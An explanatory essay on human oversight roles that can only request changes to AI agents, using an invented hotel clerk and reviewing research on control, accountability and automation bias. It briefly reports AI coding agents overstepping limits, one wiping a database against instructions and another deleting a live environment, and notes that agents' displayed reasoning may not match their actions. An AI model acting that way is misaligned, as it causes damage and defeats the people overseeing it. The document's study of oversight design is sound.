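# Human supervisors without authority over the AI systems they work with

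## What the worker can and cannot do

Companies and public bodies now use software to make many routine decisions about customers and have an employee work alongside it. The employee talks to the customer, monitors the software and reports problems. Some of these employees can also correct the software, but others can only request a change, and the software or someone elsewhere decides whether to make it. A job with only the power to request changes is called a request-only role. It is usually held by a front-line worker, meaning an employee or contractor who deals directly with the system and the people it affects. Policymakers and AI companies rely heavily on these workers, since "human oversight" is their usual answer to the worry that an automated system will make a mistake nobody catches.

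In a simple invented example, a clerk works the night desk of a hotel where an AI agent controls bookings, room access and refunds. (An AI agent is software, usually built on a language model, that carries out a task in several steps without a person directing each one.) At eleven o'clock a couple arrive with a confirmation e-mail. The agent has cancelled their booking as a no-show and released the room, so the lock system will not issue a key. The clerk can see the cancellation and can tell it is wrong because the guests are standing there. The clerk can type a request to the agent, which replies that the cancellation follows hotel policy, or file a ticket with the vendor, whose support staff will read it in the morning. The clerk cannot restore the booking, make a key or switch the agent off.

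The hotel is fictional, but its software is close to what hotels can already buy. According to Hospitality Today's *Apaleo adds chat-based copilot for hotel operations* (2026), the software company Apaleo has built an assistant into its hotel-management system that assigns rooms, extends stays and resolves overbookings when staff type a request. Canary Technologies, which sells a hotel agent, describes an agent that completes tasks within its limits by itself and hands the rest to staff. The clerk's helplessness, however, is invented. In Mews' *First steps toward AI agents in the front office*, a software company's account of its own room-allocation assistant, the software recommends and the staff approve, so they have much more control than the clerk in the example.

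### Seven powers inside one phrase

The hotel could truthfully say that it keeps a "human in the loop". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the phrase to aviation, where the human was there to prevent harm; to the debate on autonomous weapons, where the human authorised the action; and to machine learning, where people's responses are used to train the model. A pilot, an officer and a data labeller have very different controls. As the University of Kent's *Is a Human in the Loop Enough?* argues, the phrase alone tells us very little about what the person can see, decide or change.

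Supervising an AI system can involve at least seven powers. The smallest is seeing the output, which the clerk can do. Fewer workers can see the reasons behind it. The agent may have applied a rule that treats anyone absent at ten as a no-show, or it may have misread an e-mail from the guests. Without the rule and the data, the clerk cannot tell a harsh policy from a mistake. Even a detailed explanation may not settle the question because, as Mitchell and colleagues note, the reasoning an agent displays does not always reflect what drove its actions. A third power is advising, which means telling the agent or a person what ought to happen, but the recipient decides whether to act on the advice.

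Rejecting one output is an override, in which the worker replaces or cancels what the system produced in a particular case. Correcting a record is a separate action. A clerk who could override the cancellation would get the couple into a room tonight, but if the no-show mark stayed on their file, the agent might still charge them the penalty tomorrow. The European Union's AI Act also separates stopping the service from overriding an output. Its list of what supervisors of high-risk systems must be able to do, which *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) examines, has one item for disregarding, overriding or reversing an output and another for halting the system with a stop button or something similar. Stopping the system can also do damage. If the agent runs the locks, switching it off at night may leave every late arrival without a key. Changing the system means rewriting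 the no-show rule or retraining the model so that the next couple do not have the same problem.

The table shows who usually holds each of these powers. The provider is the organisation that builds the system, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it, here the hotel.

| Power | At the hotel desk | Who usually holds it | Does the clerk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing the output | Reading that the booking is cancelled | Front-line worker | Yes |
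| Seeing the reasons | Reading the rule and data behind the cancellation | Provider and deployer's IT staff; front-line worker if the screen shows them | No |
| Advising | Asking the agent or vendor to restore the booking | Front-line worker, manager | Yes |
| Rejecting one output | Cancelling the cancellation | Manager; front-line worker in some professions | No |
| Correcting a record | Removing the no-show mark | Manager, deployer's IT staff | No |
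| Stopping the service | Taking the agent offline | Manager with deployer's IT staff; provider | No |
| Changing the system | Rewriting the no-show rule | Provider; deployer's IT staff for settings | No |

This is a rough pattern, not a count of real workplaces, and a small hotel may have no IT staff. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) recommends spreading these powers among several people and gives the example of an imagined radiology department. The radiologist corrects the AI tool's report on one patient. A clinical safety officer looks for patterns across many patients, a committee can restrict the tool to certain groups of patients, and the clinical lead can suspend its use for the affected conditions and report the fault to the vendor. The framework divides such work into a real-time layer that deals with single outputs, a systemic layer that recalibrates or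 redesigns the system, and a compliance layer that enforces rules and contracts. A person who finds a risk they cannot deal with escalates it to another layer, where someone has more authority or technical access.

The radiologist in this scheme can escalate and override, but the hotel clerk can only escalate, so whether the clerk's problem is fixed in time depends on how fast somebody answers. A ticket that someone reads in the morning may be adequate for a slow problem, such as a pricing rule that overcharges a few guests a week, but it doesn't help two people who need a bed at eleven at night.

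### In the loop, on the loop, or beside it

Researchers disagree about what counts as being in the loop. Baum and Laux (2026) draw the clearest line in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, based on what happens if the person does nothing. With a human in the loop, in the strict sense, no decision takes effect until the person approves it. With a human on the loop, the system acts anyway, while a person watches and may step in. On an older scale of automation, this line falls between two neighbouring levels. At one, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At the next, it goes ahead unless the human vetoes the action within a limited time.

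The clerk is not a gate, since the agent cancelled the booking without asking. The clerk counts as a switch only if the definition is read broadly. A typed request might lead the agent to restore a booking, so the clerk can alter an outcome, but the agent decides whether to comply. The clerk would not qualify as a human overseer under Baum and Laux's definition, which requires systematic preparation and a position from which the person can intervene to reduce risk substantially.

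Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, define a human in the loop as anyone involved in a particular algorithmic decision, whether or not they are effective. They chose a broad definition because the law often puts people into these positions without making sure they can do the job, and a stricter definition would leave those people out. Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019), in *Strange Loops*, require the person to have some meaningful influence over individual cases, even if they can only move one up the queue. They regard a real employee without such influence as an ornamental part of the interface. A hotel could therefore be right to call its clerk a human in the loop under the first definition but not under the second.

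In *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), an interview study, almost all the practitioners called human-in-the-loop review, where a person approves every decision, the current default. Many expected a shift to human-on-the-loop oversight, where a person watches for exceptions. One, speaking of the energy industry, hoped to "incrementally release the human" as confidence grew. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), approving every decision gives the strongest control but is slow and turns into rubber-stamping when the volume is high, while watching for exceptions is faster but relies on vigilance that fades.

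Automation bias and nominal oversight are two different ways for supervision to fail. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. A clerk with full power to restore bookings shows this bias by trusting the screen over the confirmation e-mail. Nominal oversight is supervision that exists on paper but cannot change outcomes in practice, even if the clerk notices every error. Whether the invented hotel's oversight is nominal depends partly on what the hotel tells people. If the management presents the clerk as a receptionist, the clerk is just a receptionist with poor tools, but the oversight is nominal if the management tells guests, insurers or regulators that the clerk supervises the agent.

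### No access, no permission, or permission that costs

An employee may be unable to correct a system for different reasons, which need different fixes. In the hypothetical hotel, the obstacle is technical access, because the clerk's account has no command for restoring a booking. Training or courage would not help, so someone has to change the software.

Suppose the clerk's screen does have a "restore" button, but house rules reserve it for the duty manager, who is asleep. The clerk lacks permission. Pressing the button would work, but it might get the clerk fired. Gaube and colleagues put access and permission under the single heading of authority. This is reasonable in a general framework, but it blurs a difference that investigators need, because a worker who lacked only permission could still have chosen to act, unlike one who lacked access. A worker can also have authority under the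 policy manual that the system does not enforce. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, argue that a worker's authority to say no must be part of the system's architecture. One of their cases is a Replit AI coding agent that wiped a database in 2025 although its user had told it to leave live data alone.

In a third version of the hotel, the clerk has both the button and the right to press it, but must write a justification for every restored booking. The justifications go into a monthly performance report, and six people are waiting behind the couple. This kind of obstacle is the hardest to see from outside because the workflow chart shows the clerk with full authority. The University of Kent piece describes a similar hypothetical case in which a member of university staff receives AI-sorted student enquiries, can approve, edit or refer each one, and has dozens waiting.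 If approval takes one click and rejection takes several steps, the design favours approval. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can also reward quick acceptance of the system's output. People who must keep approving an agent's prompts develop what Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue, and stop paying close attention to what they approve.

The distinction affects how to interpret evidence. Suppose a hotel chain's staff override its AI agent in one case out of a thousand. The agent may be very good, the staff may suffer from automation bias, or they may know which bookings are wrong but have learned that fixing them is bad for their careers. The override rate alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

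### Why organisations build the role

Some of the reasons for this arrangement are commercial. Automation saves money. The Hotel Blueprint's *Airbnb AI Customer Support Savings* (2026) reports that Airbnb now resolves about 40% of its support issues without a human. Keeping a worker can also save money, since Crootof and colleagues observe that this is sometimes cheaper than building an interface customers can use on their own. Hotel chains also want every desk to give the same answer, and clerks who can make exceptions make that harder. Oracle (2026) advertises its hotel assistant as a way to "standardize operations across properties" and suggests that staff ask the software instead of a manager.

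Security is a better reason to restrict workers' access than it may seem to front-desk staff. Anyone who can issue refunds and open doors can also steal, or lose a password to a thief. In December 2025 Amazon's coding agent Kiro, assigned to fix a defect, instead deleted and rebuilt a live computing environment, and customers in mainland China lost a service for 13 hours. Amazon blamed "user error", saying that an engineer's permissions had been too broad. Medsker and Virmani reject that verdict because the engineer had no way to interrupt the agent. Still, the episode shows why a careful IT department grants access sparingly. But restricting access to prevent damage also limits which problems workers can fix.

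Organisations also have legal reasons to keep a human involved. Crootof and colleagues count over forty government policies in the United States that require human involvement in algorithmic decisions, and some software makers avoid costly regulation by keeping a physician in the process. According to Medsker and Virmani, a required review step can also shield the organisation by making the reviewer the accountable party.

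A worker's presence may reassure people who doubt the legitimacy of a decision made with AI, but it can also mislead them. Crootof and colleagues cite a study by Kirsten Martin and Ari Ezra Waldman in which people saw a legal decision as less legitimate the more AI was involved, although the source of the data mattered far more. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues describe a driver at a state motor vehicle office who has an insurance card on a phone when the rules require paper. The clerk's presence suggests that a good enough appeal might succeed, but the clerk has no authority to grant it.

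These purposes require different amounts of power. Crootof and colleagues point out that a person must be able to change the result to correct errors. Explaining a decision honestly requires understanding it but not controlling it. Being present may be enough to absorb blame. A role limited to making requests can therefore do what its designers wanted without protecting anyone from the machine's mistakes.

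Evidence about such roles therefore has to show whether they prevent harm and whether they give responsibility to the people who have power. A role prevents harm if, for example, guests get their rooms or patients the right diagnosis because somebody without authority noticed a problem and somebody with authority acted on the warning in time. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) warns that these arrangements can fail for reasons outside the human's control and that the law should avoid making the human a scapegoat. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. An organisation can also name as responsible a manager who, in the words of *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, "neither understands nor can change the system".

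## What theory says a supervisor needs in order to have control

The clerk at the night desk knows that the couple's booking is wrong and can ask the agent to restore it. Researchers in philosophy, law, engineering and computer science disagree about what control requires, and so about whether the clerk has it. Some say it depends on the person at the desk. Others say it depends on the design of the machine or the organisation around it, and on the second view a hotel can control its software even though its clerk does not.

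### Four conditions for an effective supervisor

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* gives the fullest account of what the supervisor personally needs. It treats reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight and lists four conditions for doing so reliably. The supervisor must have an action available that would avert the harm (causal power), know enough to see the risk and choose that action (epistemic access), be able to carry out what they decide (self-control), and want to reduce the risk (fitting intentions). A supervisor who lacks any one of these is not effective.

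How much causal power a supervisor needs depends on the job. A worker beside a factory robot may need a stop button, while someone supervising an AI tool that assesses university applications may only need to be able to disregard a recommendation and report the problem to the provider. Watching alone is never enough. Neither is a "pseudo-option", a control that only seems to do something, such as a broken stop button or a chance to give input that nobody in the workplace considers by default.

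The clerk's request box may be a pseudo-option. The clerk has a little causal power if the agent restores some bookings on request, but none if it answers every request by saying that the cancellation follows hotel policy. One refusal does not show whether the box is a pseudo-option, so the hotel would have to count how many requests changed anything.

A supervisor who has no power over the system can also have some control through power over its effects. The clerk may be unable to restore the booking but able to call another hotel and put the couple in a taxi. The agent's mistake stays on file, but most of the harm is gone. A clerk who may spend $150 on a room elsewhere can do more for the couple than one with a better chat window, so an employer that does not want to give its night staff access to its software could still give them an emergency budget.

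The clerk has fairly good epistemic access. A supervisor does not need perfect knowledge, and two people at the desk with a confirmation e-mail are better evidence about a supposed no-show than anything in the agent's records. But the clerk learns of a mistake only when the guest comes to the desk, and so misses the guest who read the cancellation notice at the airport and booked elsewhere. The clerk also has to know which action would help, and nobody has explained what the agent accepts as grounds for restoring a booking.

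Self-control here means the ability to choose any available course of action and follow through with it. Severe lack of sleep can remove it, and so can boredom, for example when someone watches a fleet of self-driving vehicles that hardly ever need attention. A night clerk is exposed to both. A supervisor can also lack fitting intentions. A racist who supervises a university admissions system could have full power, knowledge and self-control and use them to throw out well-ranked applicants of colour. Paperwork and performance reports can also weaken a clerk's wish to help.

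On this account, the first three conditions also make a person morally responsible, so an effective supervisor is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. A hotel therefore cannot make its clerk responsible for lost rooms by writing it into the job description, because the clerk has no causal power over them. The clerk is still responsible for sending the request, which is within their power. Several people can be responsible for the same risk, so the manager who set up the night desk may be responsible for the lost room.

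This formula is a problem because it makes knowledge a condition of responsibility. A manager who never opens the tickets does not know about the wrong cancellations and so, by a literal reading of the definition, is not responsible for them. Most people would say that the manager should have looked. To reach that verdict, the account needs a duty to find out, which the definition does not contain.

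### Responsible without authority

Engineers who study how people work with machines call the clerk's predicament the responsibility–authority double bind, an older idea associated with David Woods and colleagues. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) describes an operator who is given a role and held responsible for the outcome, but without enough authority over the processes that produce it. The clerk could turn the couple away and face their complaint in the morning, or borrow a master key from housekeeping and face a disciplinary meeting.

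Douer and Meyer distinguish the double bind from two other ways in which a person's duties can exceed their influence. An operator may have full authority over a system too opaque to supervise. Or the operator may have authority and understanding but seldom make much difference to what happens, because of how the machine and its surroundings behave. More authority solves only the double bind. If the hotel gave its clerk a "restore" button but hid the reasons for each cancellation, the clerk would no longer be in the double bind but would lack the information to judge which cancellations to reverse.

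*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets two conditions for "meaningful human control", a concept from the debate on autonomous weapons. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. The tracing condition requires that every outcome be traceable to at least one human in the chain of design and operation.

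The invented hotel has a no-show rule so that rooms do not stand empty when guests fail to come. That reason no longer applies once the guests are in the lobby. An agent that tracked the reason would restore the booking, or find another room, as soon as it was told they had arrived. The hotel's agent does neither, so it fails the tracking condition. But the hotel could fix this without giving the clerk any authority, by programming the agent to treat an entry of "guest present" as proof that the booking is not a no-show. The couple would then get their key, although the clerk would still only be supplying information.

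The tracking condition requires the agent to respond to moral reasons, not just to its owners' wishes. Suppose the owners programmed it to cancel late arrivals' bookings on busy nights and resell the rooms at a higher price. The agent would follow their wishes very closely but fail the condition, because profit from a broken promise is not a moral reason.

The lost room traces most naturally to the manager who approved the no-show rule, not to the clerk. A hotel might try to satisfy the tracing condition by simply naming whoever was on the night-shift rota, but that person neither caused the loss nor could have prevented it. Whether anyone is fairly answerable in such cases is the subject of a long debate about "responsibility gaps". Tracing is therefore useful only together with an account of what the named person must be able to know and do, such as the four conditions above.

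### Signs of a rubber stamp

A person may have formal authority and still decide nothing. Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, calls this "quasi-automation", where a human only stamps the result of an otherwise automatic process. Wagner gives seven criteria for recognising it. A decision is more likely to be quasi-automated if the person has little time or few qualifications for the task, bears heavy liability when things go wrong, gets little support with stressful work, or has to adapt to the system when it should serve them. The other two criteria are whether the person has all the relevant information, and whether they have the authority to change decisions and regularly use it.

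None of the criteria has a threshold, so they give signs of whether a supervisor has control but no definite answer. Wagner's cases show how the criteria combine. In driving studies Wagner cites, people needed around 10 seconds to take back basic control of a self-driving car and 30 to 40 seconds to control it adequately. A driver may therefore have full legal authority over the car but no time to use it. Facebook's outsourced content moderators had only a few seconds for each item, and a second algorithm checked their answers.

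When police search air passengers, an algorithm scores the passengers from their booking records and social media, and officers are in theory free to ignore its suggestions. Wagner thinks it highly unlikely that they do, partly because of conversations with people who know the work. Police forces use each search to check whether the algorithm is picking the right people, so even a search that finds nothing is useful to them. Some officers can later adjust the algorithm, which gives them influence over the system, but they have hardly any over whether a particular passenger is searched. A hotel clerk with an override button could change the decision about a particular guest but would have hardly any influence over the system.

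The request-only clerk does badly on information and authority, but is not quite a rubber stamp, since the agent cancels bookings without waiting for anyone's approval. More seriously, Wagner counts rare disagreement with the machine as a bad sign, but a low override rate is ambiguous. The criterion would be more informative if it covered only cases where the machine was wrong, but an organisation would have to identify them.

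### Nine jobs for a human in the loop

These accounts mostly assume that the person is there to prevent mistakes. Crootof and colleagues list nine jobs that a policymaker might have in mind for the person, several of which have nothing to do with accuracy. They complain that policymakers rarely specify which job they want done, so nobody can judge whether the person is doing it. One person often has several of these jobs at once. The right-hand column applies the list to a worker who can only make requests.

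| Job | What the person is there for | Can a request-only worker do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fixing errors, unsuitable results and bias | Only if someone else acts on the request |
| Resilience | Taking over or stopping the system in an emergency | No, unless there is a manual fallback |
| Justificatory | Giving people reasons for a decision | Yes, if the worker can see the real reasons |
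| Dignitary | Treating the affected person as a person | Partly |
| Accountability | Answering for the outcome | Not fairly, beyond their own reports |
| Stand-in | Showing that somebody has done something about the risk | Yes |
| Friction | Slowing the system down | Only if the system waits for them |
| "Warm body" | Keeping a human in employment | Yes |
| Interface | Linking the system to its users | Yes |

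The worker can do the stand-in, warm-body and interface jobs just by being there and passing information along, but doing these jobs doesn't get the couple a room. Crootof and colleagues treat the interface job as an edge case because someone who types in data and reads out results may only appear to be in the loop.

A supervisor may have to correct three kinds of error, and a front-line worker is better placed to catch some than others. An output may be factually wrong, like the no-show, reasonable in general but wrong in a particular case, or biased. As an example of the second kind, Crootof and colleagues describe software that calculates the risk of a treatment on the assumption that blood transfusions are available, when the patient is a Jehovah's Witness who will refuse one. A worker who meets the person can often spot the first two kinds. Bias is harder for the worker to see because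 it may show only across many decisions. A clerk who saw the agent cancel one foreign guest's booking would have no way of knowing that it cancelled foreign guests' bookings twice as often as other guests'.

Whether a supervisor without authority can do the dignitary job depends on why one thinks a human decision-maker matters. Some people think human involvement is respectful in itself, and a clerk who listens to the couple can provide that. Others think respect requires a chance to contest the decision, so sympathy from someone who cannot change anything is not enough. As for accountability, Crootof and colleagues borrow the term "liability sponge" from Elish and Tim Hwang for a person who takes the blame without having had any real influence. Such a person is also a moral crumple zone if taking the blame protects the system or the people who built it.

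### How the machine consults the person

A person's influence also depends on when the machine takes their input and how it uses it. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* analyses this using the oracle machine, a concept from the theory of computation. An oracle machine is a computer that can pause mid-calculation, send a query to an outside source (the oracle) and continue with the answer. In a human-in-the-loop system, the oracle is a person.

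Because the answer to a question may not affect the outcome, the paper defines a "real query" as one whose answer can send the machine down different paths that do not all have the same possible results. If the hotel's agent asked "Is the guest present?" and released the room whatever the clerk typed, the question would not be a real query.

Systems then fall into three groups, each corresponding to a standard notion in the theory. In *trivial monitoring*, the machine makes no real queries, and the person can only let it finish or stop it. This corresponds to a function that the machine computes by itself. In *endpoint action*, the machine does its work, makes exactly one real query and outputs the person's answer. This corresponds to a many-one reduction, with the person as the oracle. In *involved interaction*, the machine makes more than one real query, possibly with no limit fixed in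 advance. This corresponds to a Turing reduction, which allows any number of calls to the oracle at any stage.

A car's route planner, for example, could show the driver one route to accept or reject, offer several to choose from, or involve the driver from the start in deciding when to travel and where to stop. The number of questions is not a reliable guide to the driver's influence. Answering twenty fixed yes-or-no questions about speed, fuel and so on is still an endpoint action, because in principle the planner could replace them with a single choice from a list of 2^20 options, a little over a million, although no driver could use such a list.

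The formal account also covers interventions that the machine did not prompt, such as the clerk's typed request. If some requests lead the agent to restore a booking, they are real queries and the clerk takes part in the decision. If no request ever could, however many the clerk sends, the clerk has less influence than someone in trivial monitoring, who can at least stop the machine.

This precisely separates a real channel from a fake one, but it has two limits. It concerns whether requests can have an effect, not how often they do, so an agent that gave way to one request in ten thousand would still be making real queries. It is also hard to apply from outside. An observer who saw a hundred refusals could not rule out that requests can matter, though one booking restored because of a request would prove that they can. The paper acknowledges that a machine may ignore the human's answers,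 or even invert them, behind a screen that looks cooperative.

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* favours involved interaction because each real query reveals something about what the machine is doing. But the more often human and machine hand the work back and forth, the harder it becomes to say whose contribution led to a bad result. The paper calls this trade-off between explanation and responsibility unavoidable. It is probably milder for request-only roles, where dated requests and refusals would make it fairly clear who knew about the problem and who declined to act.

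### The case for withholding authority

The clerk's lack of power is not necessarily a defect. Nobody expects a receptionist who reports a broken lift to repair it, and most people would prefer that the receptionist leave the repair to someone else.

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), Chin, Chiodo and colleagues define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Achieving a goal takes a working loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention, which several people can share. In a hotel, the clerk could notice the problem, a duty manager could decide what to do and the IT department could change the record. Chin and colleagues add that control is always relative to somebody and to some level. The clerk may have no control over tonight's booking even though the hotel keeps control over its bookings in general.

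Gaube and colleagues go further and argue that effective oversight often has to be distributed, as it is across their real-time, systemic and compliance layers. People in the systemic layer may watch aggregate data over days or weeks and can notice that a model is getting worse, which is hard to see from a single output. In this scheme, a clerk who can only escalate is a normal part of the design. Making clerks escalate may even help. A clerk who quietly restored every wrongly cancelled booking could keep guests happy for months, but unless someone read the logs, the people able to rewrite the no-show rule would never learn that it was faulty.

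An intervention also requires more than authority. Gaube and colleagues list authority alongside skill, willingness, awareness of the situation and coordination with others, and they note that an intervention can itself do damage. For example, the agent may already have given the couple's room to somebody else. A clerk who restored the booking without seeing that would send the couple to an occupied room. A manager who can see all of that night's arrivals might find them another room.

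The idea of giving each task to whoever does it best goes back at least to 1951, when the psychologist Paul Fitts listed what people and machines are each good at. Crootof and colleagues call this idea a trap for regulators, because a person and a machine together form a new system with problems of its own. In the hotel, the new part is the channel between the clerk and whoever has authority. If nobody reads the tickets at night, the couple still have no room, even if each person is doing the job they are best at.

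The argument for dividing the work therefore holds only if somebody else has the power, knowledge and time to act. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of human control, leaving people responsible for harm they cannot prevent. They applied their framework to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. In the hiring case, writing down who did what showed that responsibility might be split between two designated overseers, with neither clearly holding it. These were design exercises, so they show that the framework can expose gaps on paper, but they do not test whether layered supervision reduces harm.

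Timing is the usual weak point. Chin and colleagues list badly timed interventions among the ways a control loop can fail. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) makes a similar point about AI agents that consult a human only after taking an irreversible step, which it calls "notification rather than control". A cancelled booking can be restored until the hotel sells its last room. After that, even if the clerk's request is approved, the customer can get only an apology and perhaps a refund.

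### Forty wrong bookings

To compare the two arrangements, suppose the agent handles 1,000 bookings and gets 40 wrong. The clerk notices 20 of the errors and reports 16, but is too busy to report the other four. Eight of the 16 requests succeed, but only four in time to help the guest, so the request system prevents harm in four of the 40 cases.

If the clerk had a button that restored a booking at once, and pressed it in the same 16 cases, they would prevent 16 harms, four times as many as without the button. Even with this full authority, most of the errors would remain: 24, including 20 that the clerk never noticed. Experiments are needed to find out how often real people notice a machine's errors.

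Training alone would not make up the difference. If the clerk learned to spot all 40 errors and the later proportions stayed the same, the clerk would report 32 of them, and eight of those guests would get help in time. That is half as many as would get help if the clerk had the button but no extra training.

But clerks also make mistakes. They may believe a forged confirmation, or revive a booking that the guest had cancelled. Under direct power the system carries out every one of these wrong changes. Under the request system somebody checks, and in this example only a tenth get through. Let *F* be the number of correct bookings that the clerk wrongly flags, and suppose that a wrong change does as much harm as a right one prevents. The net benefit is 16 − *F* with the button and 4 − 0.1*F* with requests. The button is better as long as

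16 − *F* > 4 − 0.1*F*, which means *F* < 12 / 0.9 ≈ 13.3.

| Correct bookings wrongly flagged | Net benefit with direct power | Net benefit with requests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 4 |
| 5 | 11 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 6 | 3 |
| 13 | 3 | 2.7 |
| 14 | 2 | 2.6 |
| 20 | −4 | 2 |

A clerk who misjudged only 1.4% of the 960 correct bookings would reach the limit of thirteen mistakes. Put another way, the button is worth having if more than about 55% of the clerk's interventions are right. This is a fair argument for caution where errors are rare and staff are easy to fool.

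The result also depends on how quickly and accurately requests are reviewed. If a duty manager answered quickly and granted 14 of the 16 justified requests in time, direct power would save only two more guests, and more than two wrong flags would make requests the better system. This is how defenders of the division of labour intend it to work. If the reviewer could not tell good requests from bad and approved half of each, it would take more than 24 wrong flags, rather than more than 13, to make requests the better system.

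The harm done by a wrong change matters most. If it were twice as bad as the harm from a wrong cancellation, because the hotel had to evict a sleeping guest, the break-even point would fall to about seven wrong flags. If it were only a tenth as bad, the point would rise to about 133. A hotel can usually give a clerk some powers and withhold others. Wrongly putting someone in a vacant room for one night does little harm, since the room would have stood empty anyway, so the hotel could let the clerk do that and still leave refunds, penalties and the no-show rule to people with more information.

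### Measuring the human share

The worked example measures benefit, while Douer and Meyer measure how much of the variation in a system's outcomes comes from the human rather than the machine. They use entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. If an outcome has several possible values with probabilities *p*, its entropy *H* is the sum of −*p* log₂ *p* over those values. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0.

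Let *Z* be the final outcome and *Y* everything the automation contributes: the information it gathers, its analysis of that information and the action it selects. Human responsibility for the outcome is then

Resp(*Z*) = *H*(*Z* | *Y*) / *H*(*Z*).

The numerator is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once we know what the automation did. The human scores 0 if the automation fully determines the outcome and 1 if the outcome is independent of the automation.

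Suppose a machine outputs yes and no equally often, and a supervisor reverses 5% of its decisions, equally often in each direction. Outcomes still split evenly, so *H*(*Z*) is 1. Someone who knows the machine's output is uncertain only about whether the supervisor reversed it. That uncertainty is −0.05 log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 log₂ 0.95, or about 0.29. A supervisor who reverses 1% of decisions scores about 0.08. The scores are higher than the percentages because rare, unpredictable changes carry a good deal of information.

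Douer and Meyer apply the measure to a simplified weapon system that classifies objects as targets or harmless, with a human who has the final word. They find that the human's share is often low even when the human performs major functions. In their model, the share is the same whether the weapon waits for approval or fires unless someone objects, because a perfectly rational operator would make the same choices in both cases. Real operators might not, especially when doing nothing is easier. Still, the result suggests that a final say doesn't guarantee a large influence. If a person relies on the machine's classification because it is usually better than their own, the machine determines most of the outcome.

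The measure does not capture whether the supervisor's changes were good. A supervisor who reversed 5% of decisions at random would score 0.29, the same as one who reversed 5% because they contained real errors. One who ignored the machine and tossed a coin would score the maximum of 1. A supervisor who reversed every decision would score 0, because anyone who knew the machine's answer could predict the result.

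The hotel figures show that influence can rise while benefit falls. If the agent's decisions and the clerk's changes both split evenly between keeping and cancelling, a clerk with the button who makes 16 justified changes in 1,000 bookings scores about 0.12. Another 13 unjustified changes would raise the score to about 0.19 but cut the net benefit from 16 to 3. A low score can also mislead, because a careful supervisor of a nearly perfect machine would rarely have reason to change anything.

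The formula has further problems when the human can only make requests. It attributes to the human any variation that the automation does not explain, which is safe only if the model of the automation is complete. A language-model agent may answer the same request differently on two occasions, and an analyst who left that out would count the agent's inconsistency as the clerk's influence. The score would also combine the clerk's influence with that of the vendor's support staff, who decide on the tickets. Douer and Meyer acknowledge that their model does not account for time, so a booking that the vendor restores the next morning raises the human score by as much as one restored while the couple are still at the desk.

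## Experiments on whether people catch and correct a machine's errors

The example of the forty wrong bookings assumed that the clerk noticed half of the agent's errors. Experiments can replace that assumption with measurements. Participants in most of these experiments have more power than the clerk, because they can reject the machine's answer and use their own. Their results therefore suggest an upper limit for a worker who can only make requests. If people who can overrule a machine miss half of its errors, people who have to ask somebody else to overrule it will prevent at most half.

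### Technicians who worked for the machine

An arrangement much like the hotel desk existed in the 1980s, when engineers were building expert systems, programs meant to solve problems, such as diagnosing a fault, the way a human specialist would. Woods (1985), in *Cognitive Technologies*, described a typical session in which the machine determined which data to collect, the user collected them, the machine offered a solution, and the user accepted or rejected it. The designers had left the user the tasks they had not automated, mostly fetching information.

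Roth, Bennett and Woods (1987), in *Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine*, studied technicians who fed data to an expert system that directed the repair. Those who stayed active did better than those who only entered the requested data. Better technicians may also be more inclined to stay active, so the comparison does not prove that activity caused the better results. But it does suggest that two people with the same formal role can differ greatly in how well they guard against a machine's errors.

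Idaszak and Hulin (1989), who ran an experiment on how far operators take part in an automated system, wrote that passive operators become unable to switch from routine scanning to detecting, diagnosing and correcting a failure. Woods gives an example from circuit design, where a program would do nearly the whole job but leave five wires for an engineer to connect. The engineer did not know why the program had placed anything where it had, so he or she had to think through the entire problem from the beginning.

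According to Woods, researchers in 1985 knew very little about how well people can tell a machine's good solutions from its bad ones. Most of what they have learned since then is discouraging.

### The final say over a risk score

Courts in the United States use risk assessments, algorithms that estimate how likely a defendant is to be rearrested or to miss a court date if released before trial. The judge still decides, and defenders of the tools argue that judges can tell when to rely on them. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, put 554 laypeople in a similar position, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid tasks. Each participant read profiles of 25 real defendants and estimated the risk for each, in steps of 10 percentage points. About 250 saw only the profiles, and about 300 also saw the algorithm's estimates.

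The reward for each prediction was 1 minus the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, which counted as 1 if the defendant broke the terms of release and 0 if not. Predicting 0% for a defendant who kept to the terms earned the full 1, while predicting 50% earned 0.75 whatever happened. A false positive was a defendant who kept to the terms after a participant had rated them as likely to break the terms.

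| Who made the prediction | Average reward | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.756 | 17.7% |
| People shown the algorithm's estimate | 0.786 | 14.8% |
| The algorithm alone | 0.807 | 10.1% |

People made better predictions with the algorithm's help, but when they changed its estimates, they made them worse. Only 23.7% of the participants who saw its estimates outperformed it. The rewards are less impressive than they look, since someone who answered 50% every time would have earned 0.75. About 30% of released defendants broke the terms of their release in the larger set of records that the profiles came from. If the sample was similar, someone who answered 30% every time would have earned about 0.79, slightly more than the average person with the algorithm's help.

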